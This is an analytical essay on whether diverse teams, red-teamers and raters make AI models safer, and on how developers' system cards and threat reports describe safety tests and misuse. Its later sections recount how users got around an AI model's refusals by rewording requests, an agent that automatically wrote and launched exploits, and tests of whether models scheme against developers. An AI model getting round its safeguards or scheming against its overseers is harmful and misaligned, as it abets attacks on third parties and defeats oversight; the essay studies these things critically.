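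The paper's figures for interview time are also hard to reconcile. It reports that interviews lasted 23 to 42 minutes and that the recordings total 4 hours and 49 minutes. Three participants answered a written questionnaire instead, but even 22 interviews of 23 minutes would total more than eight hours. The discrepancy may be a reporting error and doesn't undermine the examples, but it makes it harder to judge how much evidence supports each theme.

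A developer could test whether hiring deaf people helps a team find faults in a sign-language translator by giving the same early design to a team with deaf members and to a hearing team that consults deaf users. If the hearing team found just as many faults, the developer would have a reason to seek outside input but no evidence that hiring adds more than consultation does.

### Hong and Page's theorem

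Many people who argue for diverse teams cite a mathematical result that Hong and Page (2004) published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They modelled problem solving as a search for the best of many possible answers, and found that a randomly selected team can outperform a team of the best individual performers.

For example, suppose a team wants the best of four designs, A, B, C and D, which are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Priya can turn A or B into C, but she can't improve C. Quentin can only turn C into D. If each starts once from every design, Priya's results average 3.25 points and Quentin's 2.75, so Priya is the better individual problem solver. But two people who think exactly like Priya will get stuck at C unless they start from D, while Priya and Quentin together always reach D.

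The theorem generalises this example under four conditions. Every problem solver must fail from at least one starting point. Whenever the group has not reached the best answer, some member must be able to improve on the current one. A single solver must have the highest average performance. A second copy of any solver must add nothing, which follows from how Hong and Page defined a solver. Then, with enough random draws from the pool, a random group will beat an equally large group of the best individuals drawn.

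The mathematician Thompson (2014) argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this conclusion is little more than a restatement of the assumptions. She illustrated this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption such a group always finds the best answer. A group made up of the 50 best solvers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins because it contains every solver, including the best one.

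Page advised companies choosing 200 employees from thousands of candidates to keep the theorem in mind and "seek out difference", provided the candidates were all smart. Thompson objected that the theorem applies only if a company can clone its applicants and hire far more people than there are distinct applicants, which no employer can do. She also found that the theorem as originally stated fails if two answers can have the same value, though an extra assumption fixes this.

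Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation, which doesn't need clones. Each of its 6,840 solvers searched a ring of 2,000 numbered positions by repeating its own sequence of three step lengths. A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the places where two solvers' sequences differ. Thompson reasoned that if diversity caused the success, the most diverse groups should do best. She built groups with the highest possible diversity, and each did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already use to improve many algorithms.

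Two replies defended Hong and Page. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* called Thompson's criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to its validity, but called her discussion of randomisation valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that diversity does explain the random groups' success, and that the dispute showed a need for clearer measures of diversity.

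The measure does look poor. It treats the sequences (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because no number is in the same place. But a solver repeats its sequence in a loop, so solvers using these two sequences take the same steps in the same order and differ only in where they begin. A group with the highest possible score on this measure could contain several solvers that search in nearly the same way. Thompson's test counts against Hong and Page's measure of diversity, but it does not show whether a better measure would predict success.

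Even so, the simulation is weak support for a hiring policy. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated and analysed the models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. The result also depends on Hong and Page's puzzle, which gave neighbouring positions unrelated values, so skill counts for little. In simulations where similar answers have similar values, groups of the best performers tend to beat diverse groups. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proved an opposite theorem, "Ability Trumps Diversity", from different assumptions. That both theorems can be proved suggests that each result depends mostly on its assumptions.

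Hong and Page's work still supports a more modest point, that an employer is wrong to assume the people with the highest individual scores must form the best group. Mayo-Wilson, a philosopher commenting on the debate, noted that choosing the best individuals seems obviously right for a relay team, but that Hong and Page showed it isn't logically guaranteed to be right for every team. Only evidence from real teams can show how often the employer's mistake matters in practice.

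The theorem also concerns a different kind of diversity from the one companies usually report. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a press release on the 2004 paper, "diversity" meant differences in how people represent and attack a problem, not necessarily in race, gender or age. That definition fits professional diversity better than demographic diversity. To apply the theorem to gender, one would have to show that men and women approach a given task differently. The correlated errors in Cowgill's experiment are some evidence that they do, for one task.

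The theorem is also hard to apply to harm because Hong and Page assume that problem solvers always know whether a new answer is better than the old one, which developers often don't. If nobody on a team realises that a chatbot insults Hausa speakers, or if the team disagrees about whether an answer is harmful, a wider range of problem-solving methods won't by itself lead the team to the best design.

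### Evidence from other teams

Research on how diversity affects human teams gives mixed results. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* describes the empirical findings as contradictory, with both positive and negative effects on performance. Some of the studies that de Souza Santos and colleagues reviewed found that diverse software teams were more productive and creative, while others found misunderstandings, slower decisions and more personal conflict. In some globally distributed teams, gender diversity increased tension without necessarily improving performance.

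Some of this disagreement may come from differences between tasks. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability mattered more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. The first finding agrees with the averaging formula, since estimates that are too high can partly cancel those that are too low. A group can't produce a correct proof by averaging its members' attempts, because a single correct proof is more useful than many different failed ones.

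AI development includes both kinds of work. Estimating how often a model will give dangerous medical advice resembles the first, and fixing a fault in the training software resembles the second. A general finding about "diverse teams" would therefore be hard to apply to a laboratory without knowing which kind of work its staff were doing.

Team performance is also a poor measure of how much harm a system does. Most research on software teams looks at results such as productivity and teamwork, but a faster team may release a harmful product sooner, and a team may look unproductive because its arguments delay a bad release.

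### When a model writes the code

The engineers in Cowgill's 2019 experiment built their own algorithms. But when engineers have a language model write most of their code, some of their mistakes will come from the model. Colleagues who use the same model will share those mistakes regardless of their backgrounds.

The averaging formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a shared coding model accounts for three quarters of the variance in each engineer's errors, and the engineer accounts for the rest. Suppose also that the engineers' own errors are unrelated to the model's and, as before, correlate at 0.8 in the similar pair and 0.2 in the dissimilar pair. The overall correlations are then 0.95 and 0.80, and with s = 10, averaging gives a spread of 9.9 points for the similar pair and 9.5 for the dissimilar one. The dissimilar pair's advantage shrinks from nearly two points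 to less than half a point. The three-quarters figure is only an assumption, but any large shared source of error would have a similar effect. Using two different coding models might then improve accuracy more than using two different engineers, provided the models don't make the same mistakes.

This argument covers writing code but not the earlier decisions, which can determine whether a system is biased at all. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows this with a model of police searches. Officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband based partly on unrecorded signs, such as a person's behaviour. If officers are biased against Black pedestrians and search them on weaker suspicion, more of those searches will find nothing. An algorithm trained on the search results will then rate Black pedestrians as less likely to carry contraband, and the more biased the officers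 are, the lower the rating. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

The algorithm instead learns the officers' bias if the developer trains it to predict whom the officers searched rather than what they found. It can learn the same bias if the developer assumes that everyone the officers didn't search carried nothing. Bias reversal also requires accurate records of what officers found, and the records would be inaccurate if officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored it on white ones.

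The code for these versions might differ by only a few lines, and a coding model could write any of them. Someone still has to notice the choice and ask how the records came about. A former police officer, or someone the police have often stopped, might think of this sooner than a software engineer would. Cowgill's experiment can't show whether they would, because the researchers chose the data and the target before the engineers began.

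## Does it matter who tests and rates a model?

Once a developer has a working model, people outside the engineering team also shape it. Red teams choose what to try and decide whether an attempt succeeded. Raters label answers for safety, and the developer uses these labels to judge whether the model is ready for release. Raters also compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

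Testing and rating can both go wrong when the people doing them have similar backgrounds. A red team won't test for an insult that none of its members know, and a rater who doesn't recognise it will label it safe. If she also prefers the insulting answer to the other one, training on her ratings will make such answers more common.

Sometimes the same people test a model, rate its answers and decide what counts as harmful. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot say harmful things. At each turn a worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, but the researchers did not define "harmful". They trained a model on the workers' choices to score answers for harmlessness, then used it to make their chatbots safer. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.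 Of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether a worker's background affected the attacks.

They did check whether people agreed on what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers calculated Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

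κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale, 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, and 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. If half the attacks had succeeded, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so much disagreement, the choice of rater can easily change the label. But kappa can't show whether people disagreed because of their backgrounds, the vague question or carelessness.

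### Matching raters to the people a model might insult

In January 2024, Google DeepMind looked directly at the backgrounds of the people who test and rate a model. For *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) recruited 313 people and aimed for an even spread across gender and ethnicity. Of these, 225 held a total of 8,360 conversations with a company's model while trying to make it break a safety rule, and 286 rated conversations. Many did both, but nobody rated their own conversations.

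Software generated each tester's instructions by randomly filling in a template. The instructions named the rule to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the rest. Two members of the group then normally rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and the researchers also collected outsiders' ratings for comparison. Medical professionals rated conversations on medical topics, and fact-checkers rated those on public affairs.

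For hate speech, group members judged that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The paper gives the outsiders' rate for the two rules combined as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Neither can be right if their rate was 41% for each rule.

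The two sets of raters also objected to different things. Group members more often flagged indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to flag conversations in which the model failed to challenge a user's hateful statement. A developer that relied on only one set of raters would probably miss some of what the other noticed.

When the first two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person, matched in the same way, read the conversation and both raters' written reasons, then added a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. The written reasons helped distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Some raters disagreed about whether a story with a bigoted character counts as promoting hate, which a developer can settle by rewriting the rule. Clearer rules are less likely to help when people disagree about whether an oblique remark is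 insulting.

STAR supports matching raters to the targeted group more than it supports matching attackers to it. Group members were not significantly better than outsiders at making the model produce hateful or stereotyped answers about their own group. However, the instructions specified which rule to attack and whom to target, so the study couldn't show whether a more varied team, without such instructions, would think of harms that a uniform team would overlook.

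It also had no correct answers to check ratings against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group know the relevant slurs and tropes, and have a better claim than outsiders to judge what offends them. That seems right for hate speech, but more flagging isn't always better. A model that refuses every conversation someone might flag could also refuse to help a person describe abuse they have suffered.

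### How a majority vote can cancel out a varied pool

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had all of them rate the same 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 ratings for each conversation, compared with three to five in most rating tasks.

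*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings together with a related set, covering 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in total. They found that ethnicity, gender and age affected safety ratings in combination, with especially strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Some groups were small (only ten raters were Indigenous), so the findings about them are less certain.

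In one conversation a user talked about looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so the typical gap may be much smaller.

The example is still useful for seeing what happens when a developer uses three raters and takes a majority vote. If each rater is as likely to say "unsafe" as the members of their group were, the chance that the vote labels the reply unsafe is:

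| Three raters | Chance of an "unsafe" label |
|---|---|
| Three White raters | 30% |
| Two White raters and one Black rater | 45% |
| Three Black raters | 78% |

Adding one Black rater to the pool helps, but the majority vote would still label the reply safe more often than not. A company could recruit a varied pool and still lose much of the benefit by keeping only the majority's answer.

### Does the trained model change?

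Differences in ratings affect users only if they change the resulting model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany. The raters scored chatbot answers on gender-related topics for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven fairly small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on ratings from different groups. Each group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings.

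They also varied some technical choices, including the training method. They used either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers the model has produced.

| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings v. men's | Toxicity | 3.5 lower |
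| Liberals' ratings v. conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher |
| White raters' ratings v. Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher |
| Five-point scale v. two-point scale | Toxicity | 4.4 lower |
| All ratings kept v. majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 lower |
| DPO v. GRPO | Toxicity | 13.9 lower |

The choice of raters changed the models, but only by 3 to 5 points, and some technical decisions mattered more. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative doesn't help much in predicting how she will rate a particular answer.

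These comparisons set one group against another, so they don't show that a varied pool produces a safer model. Read literally, the first row favours hiring only women, since a mixed pool would presumably fall between the two groups. The case for a mixed pool therefore needs a further argument. One is that fairness requires a model used by everyone to reflect more than one group's judgement. Another is that a mixed pool catches harms that no single group would catch, which Ali and colleagues did not test.

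The results for emotional awareness are also hard to interpret. Conservative and Black raters gave the original answers higher marks for this quality than liberal and White raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. The scores came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. If its standard for emotional awareness is closer to that of White or liberal raters, the scores partly measure agreement with those raters. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that leaves open whose standard the experts were using.

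The majority-voting result comes closest to testing whether variety matters, because it compares ways of using ratings from the same mixed pool. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, averaging the ratings by 22.9, and taking a majority vote by 15.8. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 3.9 points. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which is plausible, though the amount of data may explain part of the result. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, so the last method probably had much less training data. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per answer.

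### When only a specialist can judge

Demographic variety among raters does little to help with questions that require expertise. Suppose a model answers a request for a nerve agent with a confident list of steps. Most people can see that the request is alarming, but only someone who knows the relevant chemistry can tell whether the answer is nonsense or solves the hardest part of the problem. A lay rater might label both kinds of answer equally dangerous, so the developer would not learn that one model is a much greater threat than another.

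In Anthropic's 2022 tests, some crowdworkers asked the chatbot about making bombs or methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether the workers were qualified to judge the replies. The researchers also found no attacks that asked the model to write harmful code, although its training data included code. They thought a group with more specialists might have tried this, and suggested asking outside organisations with expertise in particular fields to test the models.

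Experts in trust and safety, the field that handles abuse on online services, labelled all 350 DICES conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The crowd wasn't necessarily wrong in these cases. The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, which cover things like promoting brands, which an ordinary person may not consider unsafe.

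The people who test models seem to come from a narrow range of professions. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners in eight countries, all with a background in computer science and 15 of them PhD students. *Organization Matters* (2025) drew on a wider mix that included product managers and outsourced testers, but only one specialist from another field, an expert on risk and crisis management. Both samples are small, but they are consistent with *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which cites earlier research to claim that most employees who red-team have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law or ethics.

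*Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public, with no training in attacking systems, can reveal uses and failures that experts wouldn't anticipate, such as a model that breaks down in a particular dialect. *STAR* also warns that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise when given exact instructions on what to attack.

### Consulting people outside the company

A developer can consult specialists and members of the public without employing them. *Comments on RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, by Fleisig, Jin and colleagues, recommends to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that teams of evaluators include people from each relevant background. It also calls for users and other affected people to help design a model, as well as give feedback on it afterwards.

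Their third condition, that the designers be accountable for responding to the feedback, may be the hardest to meet. Fleisig and colleagues point to research inside AI companies which found that even good tools for assessing harm achieve little when staff lack the time or incentive to use them. The same may be true of outside feedback. The recommendation rests mainly on evidence that people from different backgrounds want different things from a model. That evidence doesn't show whether consultation makes a model safer. Finding out would require comparing models developed with and without it.

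### Are the ratings stable enough for variety to matter?

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem, which is that the same person often rates inconsistently. They examined a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, one person's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version of it. In another dataset, someone rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

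If ratings are this unstable, a gap between two groups might be an accident of wording. Replacing some raters with people from another group should still leave the pool about as noisy as before, because in the same study demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent raters.

Noise in ratings is a reason to use more raters and repeat some questions, but not to choose raters who resemble each other. Suppose each rating scatters around its group's average with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the averages of two groups are 10 points apart. If a developer takes half its raters from each group, the average of n ratings has a standard error of 20/√n, the same as for n raters from one group. Mixing the groups changes what the average represents but doesn't make it less precise. Detecting the gap between the groups is harder.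 With two raters from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 20 points, twice the gap itself, and with 50 from each it is 4 points.

Noise of this kind also can't easily explain STAR's result on hate speech, since random inconsistency should affect group members and outsiders alike.

The reply is weaker where raters err in the same direction, because averaging removes only errors they don't share. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of the gap, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the effect is real, adding more raters of any background won't remove it.

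The evidence about wording is also limited, because it comes from only three pairs of prompts. At least one pair was technical, and a rater who knew nothing about reactors might not have realised that the two versions asked for the same thing. If so, the large swing is partly a reason to use specialists. Repeating questions also won't reveal that raters consistently understand a term differently from each other, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Asking for written reasons, as STAR did, is more likely to reveal these differences.

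### How far machines have replaced human testers

Most published red-teaming methods are now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 examples and classed 190 as automated and 38 as manual. Because this is a count of publications, it doesn't show what share of testing inside companies still involves people. Researchers also have more reason to publish a new automated method than another round of human testing. Many published tests don't come from companies. Of the 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories identified in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, industry alone produced 19.

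People still have a good deal of influence over automated testing, and each person's blind spots may matter more when fewer people take part. Someone writes the instructions that tell an automated tester which harms to look for, and Feffer and colleagues found that these instructions substantially affected the results. If that person has never heard of a particular slur or type of fraud, the system may run thousands of tests without trying it. Automated raters can have a similar problem. Anthropic's harmlessness model learned from crowdworkers' choices and then scored the attacks, so any harm those workers consistently failed to recognise could affect every score.

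Outsiders can rarely check who tested and rated a model. In 2024 Weidinger and colleagues noted that very few red-teaming reports gave the demographics of the people who judged the results, and it is unclear whether developers have improved since. Anthropic's 2022 paper did better than most, but its demographic survey covered only about a third of the testers. Feffer and colleagues found that some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions testers received. A reader who knows neither who the testers were nor what they were told can't tell whether a low count of harmful answers came from a safe model or from testers who didn't know what to look for.

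## What do developers publish about safety tests and misuse?

Developers' routine disclosures are mostly system cards, which cover safety tests, and threat reports, which cover misuse. In both, the company writes about its own product and decides what to include. Threat reports can also cover only the misuse that the developer noticed.

### System cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a convenient guide to what a full account of testing would contain. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It had experts grade nine developers, using system cards (which it calls model cards), research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Six of its indicators are about testing:

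- whether the developer tests for dangerous abilities
- how hard its testers try to bring those abilities out
- whether it runs trials to measure how much the model helps people do harm
- whether independent experts review the results
- whether outsiders test the model before release
- whether the company pays people who report flaws

A finding that "the model failed" means little unless the card also gives the number of attempts and the tools the testers had. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing working attack code each time someone asks. A tester who asks once will probably see it fail, but someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), if the attempts are independent.

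If a model refuses all 100 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because the upper 95% confidence limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. At that rate, 10,000 dangerous requests from users would produce about 300 harmful answers. The limit also assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model can keep rewording their requests until one works.

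The cost of a run can also mislead readers who don't know the success rate. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits for them, with some runs costing under $50. At $50 per run, an exploit would cost $50 if every run succeeded, but $5,000 if only one in 100 did, which would put off many more criminals.

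The institute's reviewers found large differences in what companies test. They credited OpenAI with the broadest set of tests and praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models can do AI research unaided or scheme against their developers. They criticised xAI for having no data on its models' ability to do AI research. They also wanted Anthropic to replace its qualitative danger thresholds with numbers. Outsiders will struggle to check a test score against a threshold defined only in words.

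A card published at release also comes too late for some risks, because employees may already have used the model widely. The reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the dangers of internal use before it becomes widespread.

### Anthropic's threat report of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven sections address cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and fraud, and illicit distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities).

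Page counts are a poor guide to how common each type of misuse is. According to the contents list, Anthropic devotes 40 pages to influence operations, 37 to cyber operations, and four to scams and fraud. Routine fraud could be far more common than espionage and still get fewer pages because there is less to say about it.

Anthropic wrote that the cases it published "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. According to *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its team's methods, Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Some cases therefore depend on someone outside the company noticing first. For example, a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to an account that was producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African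 Republic.

For many misuse cases, Anthropic lists technical indicators, which are traces that other companies can search for on their own systems. These include the attackers' internet addresses, domains, Telegram groups and fake social media accounts. The company also names the malware in some cases and describes the instructions that attackers wrote for their AI agents. These details help a security team much more than a general warning that criminals use AI.

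Anthropic also tries to estimate how much difference AI made, which it calls "uplift". It defines uplift both as a boost in capability and as the extra harm done with AI compared with no AI. Capability can increase without adding harm, since a hacker might break in twice as fast but steal the same files. For cyber operations, Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth. One group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone French-speaking hacktivist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14 of them.

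Anthropic judged that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That may well be right, but nobody observed the same hacker working without Claude, Anthropic's model, or with a rival's model. A trial that gives the model to only some participants can provide that comparison, at least for the tasks it includes. Anthropic also cautions that a more autonomous operation isn't necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

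The company rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads. Category One content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale doesn't measure whether the content changed anyone's mind or how much of its reach was due to AI. The radio operation scored Category Four, one of the higher ratings in the report, but it used a station that already broadcast every day.

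The report also includes some evidence on how well Claude's safeguards work. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the radio operation, and the user switched to anonymous sources. In a Malaysian case, the user negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building the same tool. These examples show that a refusal can stop one request without stopping the project, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate.

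### A network of 70 fake news sites

In a threat report, Anthropic describes a case it labels GTG-54002, in which someone in France registered the domains for about 70 news websites within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but they all ran on the same infrastructure. Anthropic traced them to a French digital advertising agency, which it names.

The operators used Claude to mass-produce articles. In each prompt, they required a fixed format, a set length, and three or four links to other articles on the site, so that software could publish the output automatically and search engines would rank it higher. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes giving the same story opposite political slants for different audiences. The operators added invented bylines, gave each site a matching account on X, and used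 more than 250 other fake accounts to comment on the articles.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic banned the operators, shared a sample of the sites and accounts, and published the identifier linking the sites. It rated the network Category Two because it found no evidence that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

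Anthropic's description of a "heavy focus" on Congo seems too strong, since only 318 of the articles, or 3.6%, were about that country. The fake accounts that first followed the network are better evidence of an interest in Congo, because most of them had ties to the country. Anthropic suspects there was a customer with a stake in the conflict but couldn't confirm it, and it found no evidence that a government was involved.

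Anthropic also wrote that it disrupted the network "early". If the dates it gives for the whole report are right, the ban came in December 2025 or later, at least 11 weeks after the near-identical articles appeared. The ban was early in that the network had few real readers, but the operators had already had months to publish.

Outsiders can verify only some of Anthropic's claims. They can visit archived copies of the sites, compare the articles and look up when the domains were registered, but they can't see the prompts, so they have to trust Anthropic about what Claude did. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that the claims "cannot be verified". Some other cases have outside support. Two months before Anthropic's report came out, Microsoft described the method that a Russian espionage group used to attack hotel guests through their Wi-Fi.

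### Anthropic's banned accounts and Google's tracker

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff summarised what each account had done and matched it to known attack techniques. They concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out less for their technical skill than for how they organise AI agents to work together.

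A study of this size can support percentages, unlike a handful of selected cases. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use was making offensive tools such as malware, at 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560. Because the study covers only accounts Anthropic had already caught and banned, this figure doesn't show what share of hackers or Claude users write malware with AI.

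The 832 accounts also can't be read as 832 people. Anthropic found that one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, so counting accounts overstates the number of people. Stolen API keys can have the opposite effect. The French-speaking hacktivist used them for a month, which made his activity look like that of the keys' owners.

Google draws on a wider range of evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, and of other companies' tools. The 16 November edition uses evidence from break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and from Google's tracking of attackers and its own defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google can therefore see some attacks that a model developer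 would miss. But it usually sees them after the attacker has reached a victim, whereas Anthropic can sometimes see an operation while people are still building it.

The main case in November came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the server ran a program called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. The program compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it, presumably at sites that had not yet updated. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. But two months earlier, Anthropic had described AI agents that searched for flaws in live websites and exploited them without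 supervision.

| Publication | Frequency | Scope | Totals | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Irregular; earlier reports in March, August and November 2025 | Seven kinds of Claude misuse | Selected cases, including nine influence operations | Domains, internet addresses, fake accounts |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | One study covering a year | Cyber misuse of Claude | 832 banned accounts | Attack techniques |
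| Google, November 2026 | Quarterly | Misuse of Gemini and other tools | Selected cases | Detection rules for one attack tool, advice on defences |

The selected cases in Anthropic's September report also include six on conventional weapons and five on biology, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign* (2026). OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, and the Future of Life Institute counts these reports among the company's strengths.

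Anthropic and Google both found attackers using PentAGI, a free program that coordinates AI agents, and criminals stealing access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant dealt with victims who lost more than $100,000 in a day to such theft. The shared findings are good evidence that these practices exist, though they may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares intelligence with others in the industry. They reveal little about how common the practices are.

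### Why more cases may not mean more misuse

The number of cases a developer finds depends on how much misuse there is and on how much of it the developer detects:

cases found = true cases × share detected

Suppose a developer finds 50 cases in its first year and 100 in its second, but its detection also improves:

| | Cases found | Share detected | True cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 10% | 500 |
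| Second year | 100 | 40% | 250 |

In this invented example, the number of cases found doubles while the true number halves, so a reader who saw only the first column would conclude that the problem was getting worse. Detection also changes in practice. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated the software that looks for its highest-risk users, so counts from before and after June 2026 aren't comparable.

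The size of an increase sometimes limits how much of it better detection could explain. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Google counted 22 of these in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025, according to Help Net Security. Better detection could explain the whole increase only if defenders caught no more than 8 in 22 exploits, or 36%, in 2025. If they caught half, the true average was 16 and there was a real increase. But a single month is a small sample, and the count doesn't show how much of any increase was due to AI.

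Threat reports include only the misuse that a developer detects and then chooses to publish. If one report describes nine influence operations and the next describes twelve, the increase could come from more operations, better detection or a decision to publish more cases. Even a complete count would not give the rate of misuse, which also depends on the number of users. If misuse doubled while the number of users tripled, misuse per user would fall.

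The cases a developer finds may also differ from those it misses. Google thinks that attackers who use the new AI frameworks trade stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch. In an Iranian case, Anthropic identified the users partly because they kept mentioning their employers and roles to Claude. More careful users are probably under-represented. Anthropic's finding that most influence content drew little real engagement therefore covers only the operations it caught, not successful ones that went undetected. Anthropic also caught some operations before they could find an audience.

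The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Anthropic found no misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models in the cases it reported, except for one distillation case. It credits Mythos's safeguards with making harmful cyber tasks much harder, which may be part of the reason. But people also had much less opportunity to misuse Fable 5 than the older models. It only reached the public in June 2026, and the US government ordered it suspended within days, according to the Future of Life Institute.

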